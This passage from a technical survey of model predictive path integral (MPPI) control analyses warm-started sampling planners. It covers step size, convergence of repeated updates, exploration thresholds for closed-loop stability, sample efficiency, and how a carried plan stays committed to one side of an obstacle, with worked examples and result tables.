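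$$\sum_t \big\| \theta_{t+1}^{*} - \Phi(\theta_t^{*}) \big\|,$$

the total distance between each new optimum and the shifted old one.

For a linear model with quadratic costs and the Riccati terminal cost, the optimal plan is a fixed matrix times the current state. If the controller applies the optimal first push and fills the last place in the shifted plan with the optimal policy's push, this distance comes only from prediction error, the measured state minus the predicted one. The new optimum differs from the shifted old one by the same matrix times that error. With a perfect model and no disturbances, the error is zero, and so is every term in the sum.

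Hall and Willett's theory assumes convex losses, which have no separate local optima. A robot that can pass an obstacle on either side has a non-convex loss, so for many planning problems the theory helps explain what makes tracking hard but does not guarantee low regret. Low regret also does not mean that the objective was worth minimizing. Wagener and colleagues point out that a controller can follow its objective consistently and still perform badly because its horizon is too short or its model is wrong.

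### Step size and number of samples

Wagener and colleagues tested how the step size interacts with the number of samples, first on a harder cart-pole task where the controller must swing the pole up before balancing it. The planner's model had the wrong pole length and included random noise. When the planner minimized expected cost, a step size of 0.01 gave low cost and the number of samples mattered little. With the MPPI or cross-entropy loss and continuous pushes, the number of samples mattered more, and more samples allowed larger steps. With 1,000 samples, step sizes above the standard methods' built-in value of 1 gave significant gains over a wide range of temperatures and elite fractions.

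The second test used a one-fifth-scale car on a dirt track, first in simulation. Lap times improved with more samples, but only slightly beyond 1,920. With a suitable step size, 192 samples gave lap times within a couple of seconds of those from 3,840 samples, twenty times as many, at a step size of 1.

On the real car, with a neural network as the model, the results were less clear.

| Target speed (m/s) | Samples | Step size | Lap time (seconds) |
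|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1,920 | 1 | 31.76 ± 0.55 |
| 9 | 1,920 | 0.8 | 31.81 ± 0.21 |
| 9 | 1,920 | 0.6 | 32.83 ± 0.31 |
| 9 | 64 | 1 | 33.74 ± 0.78 |
| 9 | 64 | 0.8 | 33.84 ± 0.80 |
| 9 | 64 | 0.6 | 33.61 ± 0.74 |
| 11 | 64 | 1 | 31.05 ± 0.67 |
| 11 | 64 | 0.6 | 30.30 ± 0.56 |

The car had weaker batteries in the 64-sample runs, so the table's results can't be compared across sample counts. At 9 meters per second, a smaller step made the car slightly slower with many samples, because it took a longer path, and made no visible difference with few. Wagener and colleagues suggest that the steering servo smoothed out the noise. At 11 meters per second, the lap times still overlap within their error margins, but the car drove smoothly throughout with a step size of 0.6, while with a step size of 1 it often wobbled, turned around once and crashed in one trial.

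When each round has few samples, a smaller step helps because it averages over successive rounds. Each round's weighted average contains sampling error, and these errors are independent because each round draws new candidates. If the planner moves only part of the way toward each average, the errors partly cancel, but the planner responds more slowly.

### Repeating the update on a frozen problem

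Several analyses from 2025 and 2026 ask what the MPPI update does when a planner repeats it many times while the state stays fixed. They are easiest to follow through one function,

$$F(\mu) = -\lambda \log \mathbb{E}_{U \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu, \Sigma)}\big[e^{-J(U)/\lambda}\big],$$

which is $\lambda$ times the MPPI loss in the table of DMD-MPC choices. It is a smoothed version of the cost. A plan has a low $F$ if sampling around it turns up cheap sequences, even if the plan itself is not especially cheap.

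Fazlyab, Sharifi and Wang (2026), in *Model Predictive Path Integral Control as Preconditioned Gradient Descent*, show that the exact MPPI update, with infinitely many samples, equals

$$\mu_{\text{new}} = \mu - \tfrac{1}{\lambda}\,\Sigma\,\nabla F(\mu).$$

This is gradient descent on $F$ with a step size of 1, where the matrix $\Sigma/\lambda$ rescales, or *preconditions*, the gradient. The weighted average of the candidates gives the gradient.

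*Generalized Model Predictive Path Integral Control as Expectation–Maximization* derives the same update from expectation–maximization (EM), a standard statistical method for fitting a model with a hidden variable. EM alternates between inferring the hidden variable from the current parameters and refitting the parameters to the result. Here the hidden variable is the action sequence, and the observation is an imaginary event, "this sequence is optimal", with probability $e^{-(J(U)-J^*)/\lambda}$, where $J^*$ is the lowest possible cost. If $J^* = 1$ and $\lambda = 1$, sequences that cost 1, 2 and 3 are "optimal" with probability 1, 0.37 and 0.14. The inference step reweights the candidates by these probabilities. The refitting step fits a Gaussian of fixed spread to the weighted candidates, which amounts to taking their average. EM increases the likelihood of the imaginary event, and that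 likelihood rises exactly when $F$ falls.

Fazlyab and colleagues guarantee that every exact round lowers $F$ if the smallest eigenvalue of the exploration covariance is at least $D^2/12$, where $D$ is the diameter of the set of permitted sequences. For thirty pushes limited to 10 newtons in either direction, $D^2$ is 12,000, so the noise would need a standard deviation of about 32 newtons, more than the whole range of permitted pushes. The EM argument requires no such minimum. For a Gaussian with fixed covariance, it shows that every exact round lowers $F$ until the plan reaches a stationary point, where $F$ is locally flat. The eigenvalue condition is therefore sufficient for descent but not necessary, so designers need not treat it as a lower limit on the noise.

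#### How fast the rounds converge

The EM analysis also gives the speed of convergence near a solution. Each round multiplies the error by $\text{Cov}_q\,\Sigma^{-1}$, the covariance of the reweighted candidates relative to that of the original ones. The plan therefore converges slowly when reweighting barely narrows the spread of the candidates.

For a quadratic cost the factor can be written out. In a direction with curvature $c$, one round multiplies the error by

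$$\rho = \frac{1}{1 + \sigma^2 c/\lambda}.$$

With $\sigma = 1$ and $\lambda = 1$, the error halves in every round if the curvature is 1. If the curvature is 0.1, 91% of the error remains after one round and 6% after thirty. If it is 0.01, 74% remains after thirty. Thirty rounds are therefore enough to correct the features of a plan that strongly affect the cost, but they remove little of the error in the others.

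The formula suggests more noise and a lower temperature, but both have drawbacks. In *Optimality and Suboptimality of MPPI Control in Stochastic and Deterministic Settings*, Homburger, Messerer and colleagues (2025) compared MPPI's solution with the true optimum of a deterministic problem. They found that for smooth, unconstrained problems the deviation grows with the square of the noise scale, so doubling the noise roughly quadruples it. *Finite sample guarantees of MPPI* (2026) shows that lowering the temperature brings the result closer to the original optimum but increases the number of samples the planner needs. A low temperature puts most of the weight on the few best samples, so some of these must lie near the optimum.

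*Semi-global Convergence and Finite-Sample Error Bounds for Model Predictive Path Integral Control* (2026) shows that, under its assumptions on the cost, the exact update converges geometrically from anywhere in a ball of any chosen radius around the global optimum, provided the temperature is low enough for that radius. No single temperature works for all starting points. The plan converges to a fixed point that depends on the temperature, and with a finite batch the low temperature again requires more samples.

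#### Extra rounds in practice

Fazlyab and colleagues measured how much extra sampling rounds help in a simulation of a car that steers among obstacles at constant speed. The planner used a 20-step horizon and 1,024 samples per round, and results are averaged over three random seeds.

| Method | Rounds per planning problem | Average cost | Runtime (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPPI | 1 | 26.14 | 16.8 |
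| Log-MPPI, an existing variant | 1 | 24.30 | 17.1 |
| Repeated MPPI | 5 | 23.98 | 34.4 |
| Repeated MPPI | 10 | 23.85 | 47.8 |

Five rounds cut the cost by 8% but roughly doubled the runtime, and another five cut it by only 0.5% more. Log-MPPI achieved most of this reduction in a single round, which suggests that a better sampling method can replace much of the repetition.

Extra rounds also help produce usable candidates. In a similar experiment in the EM paper, the planner had to reject 56% of candidates with one round per action and 46% with five, but five rounds used about four times as many samples in total.

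These analyses do not establish how a warm-started controller behaves, because they repeat the rounds on a fixed problem. In their linear test problem, Fazlyab and colleagues ran 20,000 rounds from one initial state, whereas a controller with one round per step updates each action in only thirty rounds, each from a different state. Both their paper and the EM paper leave receding-horizon behavior to future work. *Finite sample guarantees of MPPI* extends its error bounds to the closed loop, but only without model error.

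### When the optimum moves too fast

A simple calculation connects the frozen problem to the moving one. Consider a single push whose best value moves by $\delta$ newtons in the same direction at every control step, beyond what the shift accounts for. If one round leaves a fraction $\rho$ of the error, the error after each round approaches

$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\,\delta.$$

With $\rho = 0.5$ the push lags by $\delta$, and with $\rho = 0.9$ it lags by $9\delta$. Five rounds per step would reduce the $9\delta$ lag to about $1.4\delta$, since $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$. A cold-started planner with one round per step starts each time from the default plan, at some distance $d$ from the optimum, and ends with an error of $\rho d$. The warm start is better as long as $\delta$ is smaller than $(1-\rho)\,d$. For $\rho = 0.9$, the optimum must move by less than $d/10$ per step.

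The same calculation shows the effect of the step size. The table assumes $\rho = 0.5$ and gives the noise relative to the variance of one round's weighted average.

| | Step size 1 | Step size 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Error left after one round | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Lag behind the moving optimum | $\delta$ | $2.3\,\delta$ |
| Variance from sampling noise | 1.33 | 0.71 |

The smaller step nearly halves the noise and more than doubles the lag. This fits the car experiments, where a smaller step made the driving smoother with 64 noisy samples but the lap slightly slower with 1,920.

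Model error produces this kind of steady movement. If the planner models the pole as shorter than it is, every prediction errs systematically, and the plan needs a similar correction after every shift. Random gusts of wind have a different effect because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. Goals that move unpredictably act like model error if they keep moving in one direction.

After a sudden disturbance, the count of rounds at the start of this section overstates how well a push has been refined. Suppose someone knocks the pole and the best plan changes throughout. The next push has gone through thirty rounds, but only the last one took the knock into account. With $\rho = 0.5$, half of the error remains in that push. The push applied 0.08 seconds later has had five rounds since the knock and retains 3% of the error. With $\rho = 0.9$ it would retain 59%, which may be too much to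 save the pole. A change that the model can predict, such as a bend in a known race track, does much less damage because it enters the plan at the far end of the horizon and gets the full number of rounds.

*Deep Model Predictive Optimization* warns that after a large perturbation the warm start can bias the search toward a poor solution. It therefore uses reinforcement learning to train both the update and the shift model, which adds a learned correction to the usual shift. On a small quadrotor following zigzag paths with abrupt reversals of heading, the trained controller had up to 27% less tracking error than a standard one while using a sixteenth of the samples. Because training changed both the shift and the update, the result does not show how much the new shift contributed.

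More rounds do not always repair a stale plan. The calculation assumes that small improvements lead from the old plan to the new optimum, which fails when the better route now runs around the other side of an obstacle. *Reachability-Guided Sequential Quadratic Programming-Guarded Model Predictive Path Integral* (Didier, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of failure in a gradient-based planner that started each search from its shifted previous solution. The planner reached the goal in 26 of 100 simulated trips through a cluttered space, compared with 82 when the same solver started from a plan that MPPI had found by sampling. Local optima explain only part of this difference, because numerical trouble in finding collision-free plans also contributed to the lower figure.

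## The plan as part of the controller's state

With unlimited samples, a cold-started controller's push depends only on the position, lean and velocities it measures. A warm-started controller's push also depends on the plan it carries. Two warm-started controllers may measure the same values and still push differently, because one carries a plan that begins with a push to the right and the other carries a plan of zeros.

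Predicting the next step therefore takes both the measured state $x_t$ and the shifted plan $\tilde\mu_t$. Each control step turns this pair, the *joint state*, into a new pair:

$$\mu_t = \text{Update}(\tilde\mu_t, x_t), \qquad x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t), \qquad \tilde\mu_{t+1} = \Phi(\mu_t),$$

where $u_t$ is the first entry of $\mu_t$ and $\Phi$ is the shift. Ito and colleagues describe the warm start as turning MPPI into a *dynamical controller*, one that has an internal state of its own and forms a loop with the *plant*, the engineers' word for the machine under control.

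A controller is *stable* if the machine returns to its target after a small disturbance and stays there. For a warm-started planner, stability is a property of the joint state of machine and plan, so both have to settle. The analyses of a frozen problem don't establish this, because a real machine may move away from its target faster than the plan adjusts.

### Between the carried plan and the exact optimum

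Ito and colleagues analyzed how the plan and the plant state evolve together when the plant is linear, the costs are quadratic, the terminal cost is the Riccati cost and samples are unlimited. In this case, the first input in the exact optimum $U^*(x)$ is the one that the best infinite-horizon controller, the *linear-quadratic regulator*, would apply. Any instability in the loop must therefore come from the sampling update, not from too short a horizon.

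The cost of a plan $U$ has the form

$$J(U) = (U - U^*)^\top G\,(U - U^*) + \text{a term that does not depend on } U.$$

The matrix $G$ describes how steeply the cost rises as the plan moves away from the optimum in each direction. The weights $e^{-J/\lambda}$ then have the shape of a Gaussian centered on $U^*$, and the proposal is a Gaussian centered on the shifted plan. Multiplying the two gives a third Gaussian, whose mean lies between their centers:

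$$\mu = \tilde\mu + (I - \Gamma)\,\big(U^*(x) - \tilde\mu\big), \qquad \Gamma = \Big(I + \tfrac{2}{\lambda}\,\Sigma\, G\Big)^{-1}.$$

The new plan is a compromise between the carried plan $\tilde\mu$ and the exact optimum. When every entry has the same variance $\sigma^2$, the compromise depends on $\sigma^2$ and $\lambda$ only through $s = 2\sigma^2/\lambda$. In a direction where $G$ has eigenvalue $g$, one round closes a fraction $sg/(1+sg)$ of the gap between the two. The remaining fraction, $1/(1+sg)$, is the error factor $\rho$ from the analysis of repeated rounds. In the online-learning account, the divergence term pulls the new plan toward $\tilde\mu$.

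The measured state enters this update only through $U^*(x)$, so the matrix $I - \Gamma$ sets how strongly the controller responds to measurements. Ito and colleagues call this matrix the *feedback gain*. The exploration covariance, which determines how far the search moves in a single planning problem, also determines how strongly the controller corrects the machine over many control steps.

If the covariance shrinks toward zero at a fixed temperature, $\Gamma$ approaches the identity and the planner leaves the shifted plan unchanged. It applies the old inputs in order while the shift fills the end of the plan with zeros, so after $H$ steps the input is zero and the plant runs uncontrolled. If the covariance grows without limit, $\Gamma$ approaches zero, the carried plan no longer affects the control, and the controller becomes the exact regulator.

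For a plant that diverges exponentially without control, such as an upright pole, the loop is therefore unstable when exploration is small enough and stable when it is large enough. Ito and colleagues prove that both regions exist, but not that a single threshold separates them. Stability could in principle be lost and regained as exploration increases, although each of their pendulum calculations shows only one crossing. Below the threshold, adding samples does not stabilize the loop, because it only brings the planner's update closer to the ideal update, which is itself unstable.

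### A two-step example

An invented plant with one state variable shows the threshold in numbers that a reader can check by hand. The example is not from Ito and colleagues' paper. Its figures come from applying their formulas to

$$x_{t+1} = 1.2\,x_t + u_t,$$

with a cost of $x^2 + u^2$ per step, a horizon of two steps and a zero in the last place after each shift. Without a controller, any deviation from zero grows by 20% per step, so the controller has to push back with more than $0.2x$ to reduce it. The Riccati equation gives a terminal weight of about 1.95. The exact regulator pushes with $-0.79x$, which leaves 41% of the deviation after each step. The curvature matrix is

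$$G \approx \begin{pmatrix} 4.81 & 2.34 \\ 2.34 & 2.95 \end{pmatrix}.$$

With $s = 0.05$ (a variance of 0.025 at a temperature of 1), a cold-started planner begins with two zeros, and one round gives it a first push of $-0.174x$. The push is smaller in magnitude than the required $0.2x$, so the deviation grows by a factor of 1.03 per step.

The warm-started planner runs the same round but starts from its previous plan. That plan included a second push against the deviation, which the shift has moved to the front, where it amounts to $-0.102x$. The round keeps 81% of this push, or $-0.083x$, and adds the same $-0.174x$ as before. The total of $-0.257x$ is enough to shrink the deviation to 0.94 of its size at each step. From a deviation of 1 and a plan of zeros, the deviation after twenty steps is about 0.33 with the warm start and 1.66 with the cold start.

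The factors 0.94 and 1.03 are the *dominant eigenvalues* of the two loops, the rates at which deviations eventually shrink or grow. A loop is stable if its dominant eigenvalue is below 1 in magnitude.

| $s$ | Warm start | Cold start |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.14 | 1.16 |
| 0.05 | 0.94 | 1.03 |
| 0.2 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| unlimited | 0.41 | 0.41 |

The warm-started loop becomes stable at $s \approx 0.036$ and the cold-started one at $s \approx 0.060$. The carried plan lowers the required exploration by about 40% because it adds pushes from earlier rounds to a response that would be too weak alone. Some exploration is still necessary, since at $s = 0.01$ the carried push is so small that both loops diverge at almost the same rate.

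### The threshold on the cart-pole

The cart-pole from the earlier sections also has a threshold. Near the upright position, a lean grows by about 8% every 0.02 seconds. For a horizon of 20 and a temperature of 1, Ito and colleagues calculated that the linear version becomes stable at a variance of 0.033 (a standard deviation of about 0.18 newtons). The variance and temperature enter this calculation only as a ratio, so at a temperature of 10 the threshold would be 0.33.

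They then ran the full nonlinear simulation for 1,000 time steps, starting from a lean of 0.05 radians, with ten random seeds per setting. A run failed if the pole fell past horizontal. MPPI failed for all ten seeds at variances up to 0.032 and for none at variances of 0.1 and above. The outcome was the same with 64, 256 and 1,024 samples. These runs place the threshold between 0.032 and 0.1, a range that includes the predicted 0.033 but is too wide to confirm it. The lack of any effect from the number of samples is more informative, since failures caused by sampling noise should have become rarer with sixteen times as many samples.

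### What exploration costs in samples

Choosing a large covariance puts most candidates far from the optimum, where they receive almost no weight. The *normalized effective sample size*, $1/(K \sum_k w_k^2)$, measures how evenly the weight is spread. It equals 1 when all candidates weigh the same and $1/K$ when one candidate has all the weight. The five weights in the first cart-pole table (0.657, 0.242, 0.089, 0.012 and 0.001) give 0.40, so that round was worth about two equally weighted candidates.

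In the linear-quadratic setting, Ito and colleagues derive an upper limit for large batches,

$$\text{effective share} \le \prod_i \sqrt{1 - r_i^2},$$

where $r_i$ is the fraction of the gap that one round closes in direction $i$. The limit is reached only when the carried plan already equals the exact optimum. Closing half of the gap in one direction costs 13% of the samples. Closing half of it in twenty directions at once leaves under 6%. Lowering the temperature does not help, because $r_i$ depends only on the ratio of covariance to temperature. In the two-step example the limit is 0.97 at $s = 0.05$, 0.41 at $s = 1$ and 0.06 at $s = 10$.

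Stability requires large values of $r_i$, but sample efficiency requires small ones. Ito and colleagues call this conflict structural, and its severity depends on the plant. It is mild on the cart-pole, where the limit is 0.996 at the stability threshold and falls below one half only at a variance of 2.0, about sixty times the threshold. This leaves a designer plenty of room between the two. Their calculations for other single-input plants, summarized below, show much less room when the one input must control two unstable motions. A pole of 1.5 means that a motion grows by 50% per step without control.

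| Unstable poles | Limit on the effective share at the threshold |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.996 |
| 2 | 0.866 |
| 3 | 0.745 |
| 1.2 and 1.5 | 0.072 |
| 1.5 and 2 | 0.0085 |
| 1.5 and 3 | 0.0004 |

In the last case, 10,000 candidates would be worth at most four at the edge of stability.

Changing the shape of the covariance does not resolve the conflict. CoVO-MPC, a variant of MPPI, explores less in directions where the cost is steep. On the cart-pole, this increased the effective sample size but raised the stability threshold from 0.033 to 0.33, because the controller needed to respond strongly in the steep directions.

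#### Computing part of the plan

Ito and colleagues propose *Stabilizing Subspace MPPI* (SS-MPPI), which samples only part of the plan. On the cart-pole, it draws random values for pushes 2 to 20. For each draw, it uses one step of a standard least-squares method to compute the first push that would give the lowest cost when combined with the sampled ones. It then scores and averages the completed candidates as usual. Computing the first push has the same effect as unlimited exploration in that direction, without spreading the candidates out.

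The number of computed pushes is the smallest for which the loop is stable without exploration. In the two-step example, one is enough. If the planner always computes the first push and holds the second at zero, it pushes with $-0.95x$ and leaves 25% of the deviation after each step. On the cart-pole, SS-MPPI with one computed push did not fail at any tested variance, and its effective share stayed above 0.6.

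The other test simulated the Unitree Go2, the four-legged robot with the 120-dimensional plan, and commanded it to walk at 0.5 meters per second for 12 seconds. SS-MPPI computed the joint commands for the plan's first two time steps (24 numbers) and sampled the other 96. With MPPI and CoVO-MPC, the robot stood still or fell at variances of 0.1 and below, and walked steadily only at 1 and above. With SS-MPPI, it walked at every variance from 0.001 to 3, but steadily only at 0.3 and above. The table gives results at a variance of 1, averaged over five seeds. *Pitch* is the largest forward or backward tilt of the body.

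| Controller | Distance, 1,024 samples (m) | Pitch (degrees) | Distance, 16 samples (m) | Pitch (degrees) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPPI without terminal cost | 2.12 | 22.3 | 1.57 | 27.3 |
| MPPI | 3.85 | 4.7 | 2.56 | 10.4 |
| CoVO-MPC | 4.01 | 3.5 | 2.56 | 9.3 |
| SS-MPPI, whole plan computed | 3.45 | 4.0 | 3.45 | 4.0 |
| SS-MPPI, no exploration | 2.54 | 16.9 | 2.54 | 16.9 |
| SS-MPPI | 4.68 | 2.2 | 4.77 | 5.0 |

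With 16 samples, the robot still walked its full distance under SS-MPPI, but a third less under MPPI. Both parts of SS-MPPI contribute, since computing everything or sampling nothing gave shorter walks. Each SS-MPPI step needs 241 extra rollouts to measure how the cost responds to each command, and took 29 milliseconds, compared with 14 for MPPI. The robot expects a command every 20 milliseconds, so the comparison favors SS-MPPI by making the simulator wait for the planner.

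The robot is also weaker evidence for the instability than the pole. According to the linear model, a disturbance to the standing robot grows by only 0.13% per step, so it would only slightly more than double over the whole run. A planner with low exploration more plausibly stands still because, as the same theory predicts, it barely updates its plan. Every run began with a plan of zeros, so such a planner keeps carrying out those zeros.

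### A warm start that is stable without searching

Control theorists had treated an unfinished optimization as part of the loop well before anyone analyzed MPPI this way. In the *real-time iteration* scheme, the controller takes one Newton-type optimization step per control step, starting from the previous solution, instead of solving each problem fully. Diehl, Findeisen and colleagues proved in 2005 that the scheme can be stable when the model is exact (the *nominal* case). As Ito and colleagues note, the 2005 analysis already includes the carried sequence in the state, but the update it studies involves no exploration.

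*Suboptimal Model Predictive Control (Feasibility Implies Stability)*, published by Scokaert, Mayne and Rawlings in 1999, shows that a controller can reach its target without optimal plans. A plan is *feasible* if it satisfies the constraints of the problem. As described in the discussion of the last place in the plan, once a stabilizing policy fills that place, the shifted plan costs less than the old one by at least the cost of the step just taken. The controller can therefore accept any feasible plan that costs no more than the shifted one, and the cost of its plan will still fall at every step until the machine reaches its target. This holds even if the optimizer never finds the optimum or just returns the shifted plan unchanged.

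Allan, Bates and colleagues extended the argument in 2017 to plants with disturbances. An optimizer that stops early can return any of many acceptable plans, so the next joint state can be any of a set of possibilities. A rule that yields such a set is a *difference inclusion*. According to *Fast Switching in Mixed-Integer Model Predictive Control* (2024), the proof follows the pair of plant state and warm-started sequence through a difference inclusion, and covers the exact optimum as a special case. *Suboptimal nonlinear model predictive control with input move-blocking* (2021) adds that the robustness result relies only on stabilizing warm starts and the basic stability assumptions. Its planner, which holds each control input constant over several steps to save computation, therefore inherits the guarantee. Stability of the pair does not automatically imply stability of the plant alone,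 so the proof in *Bayesian Risk-averse Model Predictive Control with Consistency and Stability Guarantees* (2025) needs a separate result that relates the size of the warm start to the size of the plant state.

A controller that repeats its old plan is stable in the suboptimal theory but lets the pole fall in Ito and colleagues' theory, because the two fill the last place of the plan differently. Ito and colleagues append a zero, so a planner that does not search runs out of pushes. In the suboptimal theory, the controller appends the push of a policy that already stabilizes the plant.

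The two-step example confirms this. Suppose the shift fills the last place with the regulator's push for the predicted state. With no exploration, the controller applies the push that the regulator computed one step earlier. If the model is exact, the regulator would compute the same push now. The dominant eigenvalue is 0.41 for every value of $s$, the same as for the exact regulator. The exploration threshold also disappears for longer horizons and other linear plants. With unlimited samples and quadratic costs, a round of MPPI never raises the cost of the plan, so the suboptimal argument applies.

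This remedy requires a stabilizing policy, which the designer often lacks. It also reacts slowly when exploration is small. With a 20-step horizon, a gust that hits the cart changes only the newly appended push, which the cart applies 19 steps later. By then the gust's effect on the pole has grown about 4.5 times. Finally, a weighted average of a finite batch can score worse than the shifted plan, in which case the argument fails. A planner can guard against this by also scoring the completed shifted plan and keeping it when the new plan is worse.

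### Guarantees with a finite number of samples

The threshold of Ito and colleagues assumes unlimited samples. *Finite-Sample Closed-Loop Stability of Model Predictive Path Integral Control* (Yoon and Kim, 2026) studies the same linear-quadratic setting with a finite number of samples and random disturbances. It treats MPPI as the exact regulator plus an error with two parts. The *sampling error* shrinks as the inverse square root of the number of samples. The *temperature bias* draws the solution toward the carried plan and remains even with unlimited samples.

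If both parts are small enough, the regulator's own tendency to shrink deviations absorbs them. The expected deviation then decays exponentially to a residual level set by the disturbances, the approximation error and the small chance of an unlucky batch. The theorem requires that:

- the plant is linear, has no constraints and uses the Riccati terminal cost,
- the controller clips the warm start and the applied push to bounded ranges,
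- the temperature lies below a computable limit,
- the number of samples exceeds a threshold.

The guarantee holds for a finite period with a chosen probability, because Gaussian disturbances eventually push any machine out of any bounded region.

The low-temperature requirement and the exploration threshold express the same condition. Yoon and Kim's bias depends on the carried plan through $\Gamma$, which contains only the ratio of covariance to temperature. They observe that shrinking the covariance does not remove the bias, because the planner then applies the first input of its warm start. As the covariance shrinks, their theorem stops guaranteeing stability well before the loop becomes unstable. In the two-step example, their temperature condition holds only for $s$ above about 0.43, twelve times the actual threshold of 0.036.

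Yoon and Kim simulated a *double integrator*, a mass that slides without friction and has to come to rest at a given point. With 10 or 20 samples, the deviation grew even without disturbances. Adding samples removed the instability, unlike on the pole. The theory requires 153 samples here, based on a constant calibrated for the benchmark. Yoon and Kim report that 30 were enough in practice to keep the decay factor below 0.99. That figure is rough, because 50 samples still gave a factor of 0.995 in another of their experiments on the same system. The factor was 0.939 with 200 samples and 0.755 with 10,000, compared with 0.362 for the exact regulator.

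In one of these runs, the mass settled even though the normalized effective sample size averaged 0.003. With 500 samples, that means each decision was effectively based on about one and a half candidates. A low effective sample size makes the pushes noisy, but some plants can tolerate the noise. A sliding mass does not diverge exponentially, so this run provides little evidence about plants that do.

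Nonlinear plants have no general regulator to compare MPPI with, so Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Stochastic Stability of Nonlinear MPPI via Contraction Theory and Control Lyapunov Functions*, assume that a stable exact receding-horizon controller exists and prove that MPPI is also stable if it approximates that controller closely enough. The exact controller must be *contracting*, meaning that any two trajectories under it approach each other at a guaranteed rate $\beta < 1$. The part of MPPI's error that grows with the distance from the target may take up at most half of the margin $1 - \beta$. The rest of the error again leaves a residual deviation.

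The theorem was tested on a strongly damped pendulum whose target is to hang straight down. The bound held in every test, but it allowed a residual deviation on the order of 100, while the measured deviation was between 0.2 and 0.4. With weaker damping, the condition on the margin could fail, and the theorem then gave no guarantee. A damped pendulum comes to rest hanging down even without a controller, so this test does not cover the case in which the exploration threshold matters.

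The nonlinear theorem also assumes that every state in the region it covers has a single lowest-cost plan, which is always true in the linear case. This assumption excludes a robot with equally short routes on both sides of an obstacle. Yoon and Kim note that the weighted average could then still settle between the two routes, even at a temperature near zero.

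## Why a carried search stays near one local optimum, and how it leaves

A robot drives straight at a post that it can pass on the left or the right. Any series of small changes that turns one route into the other must include a route that hits the post. Such routes belong to different *homotopy classes*. Each class usually has its own local optimum, surrounded by a *basin*, the set of plans from which small improvements lead to that optimum. *Imitation Learning of Avoidance Modes for Efficient Multimodal Model Predictive Control* (Lee, Lee and Yoon, 2026) points out that a warm start chooses the class implicitly, without comparing the costs.

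### How the first choice persists

The numbers in this example are invented. At each step, the robot moves forward and its action shifts it sideways by some distance. The post is 16 steps ahead, and the robot hits it if its center passes within 0.8 meters of the post's middle. An MPPI planner draws 1,000 candidates whose actions vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.125 meters. The 16 shifts add up, so the candidates' positions at the post have a standard deviation of 0.5 meters around the planned position. Candidates that hit the post get no weight, and the rest get equal weight.

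The first plan goes straight ahead. About 110 candidates miss the post, roughly half on each side, and sampling noise typically puts their average about 10 centimeters off the middle. If the average lies to the right, the warm start centers the next proposal there, so more of its candidates clear the post on the right and the offset grows. If the post stayed 16 steps away and samples were unlimited, the second round would move the plan to 0.40 meters from the middle and the third to 1.01 meters, past the edge of the post.

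An identical robot whose first average fell to the left would steer left from the same position at the same speed. This dependence on history is called *hysteresis*. In the linear-quadratic problems of the previous section, the influence of the old plan gradually fades in a stable loop because there is only one optimum. With two basins, the difference between the robots can last until both have passed the post.

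Inoue and colleagues observed this persistence in a simulated point mass that could pass between two round obstacles or go around them. The direct route between the obstacles has the lowest plain cost. At a high temperature, however, the smoothed cost $F$ that MPPI minimizes favors a detour, because small disturbances to the direct route often cause a collision. At a temperature of 300, MPPI still took the direct route in all 100 runs, while CBO-MPPI, their planner with many centers, took a detour in 94. The median $F$ of the executed actions was 1,016 for MPPI and 821 for CBO-MPPI, so MPPI stayed in the worse basin of the cost it minimizes. The runs' actual costs were almost equal, but CBO-MPPI kept about twice as far from the obstacles.

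### The odds of finding the other side

A planner can change sides only if one of its candidates reaches the other basin. Suppose that basin begins 4 standard deviations away in one coordinate, which can be a single action or, as at the post, the sum of several actions. Each candidate has a probability of about 0.00003 of getting that far. The chance that a batch of 1,000 contains such a candidate is about 3%, and the chance that at least one appears in thirty consecutive batches is about 61%.

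If reaching the other basin requires four independent actions to each move more than 2 standard deviations from their planned values in a particular direction, the probability per candidate is $0.0228^4 \approx 2.7 \times 10^{-7}$. The nearest point of this basin is $\sqrt{4 \cdot 2^2} = 4$ standard deviations from the plan, but a candidate is over a hundred times less likely to land in it than in a basin that requires only one action to move more than 4 standard deviations.

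| What a candidate needs | Frequency | Found by 1,000 candidates | Found in 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One coordinate beyond 4 standard deviations | 1 in 31,600 | 3% | 61% |
| Four independent actions, each beyond 2 | 1 in 3.7 million | 0.03% | 0.8% |
| The same four actions, with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair | 1 in 1,600 | 47% | almost always |

The last row shows how time-correlated noise, such as the colored noise in iCEM, can help a planner change basins, because a sustained swerve no longer requires four independent noise samples to push the same way. The same correlation makes it harder to find a maneuver that pushes hard left and then hard right.

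The 61% figure assumes that the other basin stays equally far away for thirty steps. That may be roughly true when a car follows a slower vehicle and waits to overtake, but not when a robot approaches a fixed post. If the robot plans to pass 1.2 meters to the right of the post's center, a candidate must end up 2 meters farther left to clear the post on the other side, and it has fewer steps to do so as the robot gets closer.

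| Steps to the post | Distance to the left-hand basin (standard deviations) | Chance that 1,000 candidates include a left-hand route |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | 2.7 | 98% |
| 25 | 3.2 | 50% |
| 16 | 4.0 | 3% |
| 9 | 5.3 | 0.005% |

Early on, nearly every batch of samples contains both routes. By the time the post is nine steps away, the planner is in effect committed to the right-hand route, even if something now blocks it. More noise would keep the other route reachable for longer, but it would leave fewer useful candidates near the current plan. Mathisen, Vaaler and colleagues (2026) warn in *MP-MPPI* that larger perturbations often make the closed loop unstable.

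### What the planner does with a find

A candidate in the better basin changes the robot's behavior only if the update rule gives it enough influence. A planner that executes the best candidate acts on it immediately. But if the planner carries the mean of ten elites to the next step, that candidate shifts the mean only a tenth of the way toward the new route, and the next proposal is still centered near the old one. The robot could then move left on one step and right on the next, unless the candidate itself is kept, as it can be with iCEM's elite carry-over.

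MPPI's weighted average has a different weakness. Suppose 999 of 1,000 candidates pass the post on the right, 1.2 meters from the middle on average, and all have the same cost. The other candidate passes on the left, 0.9 meters from the middle, and its cost is lower by some multiple of the temperature.

| Saving (multiples of the temperature) | Weight of the find | Where the new plan passes |
|---|---|---|
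| 3 | 0.02 | 1.16 m right |
| 5 | 0.13 | 0.93 m right |
| 7 | 0.52 | 0.10 m right, hitting the post |
| 9 | 0.89 | 0.67 m left, hitting the post |
| 12 | 0.99 | 0.89 m left |

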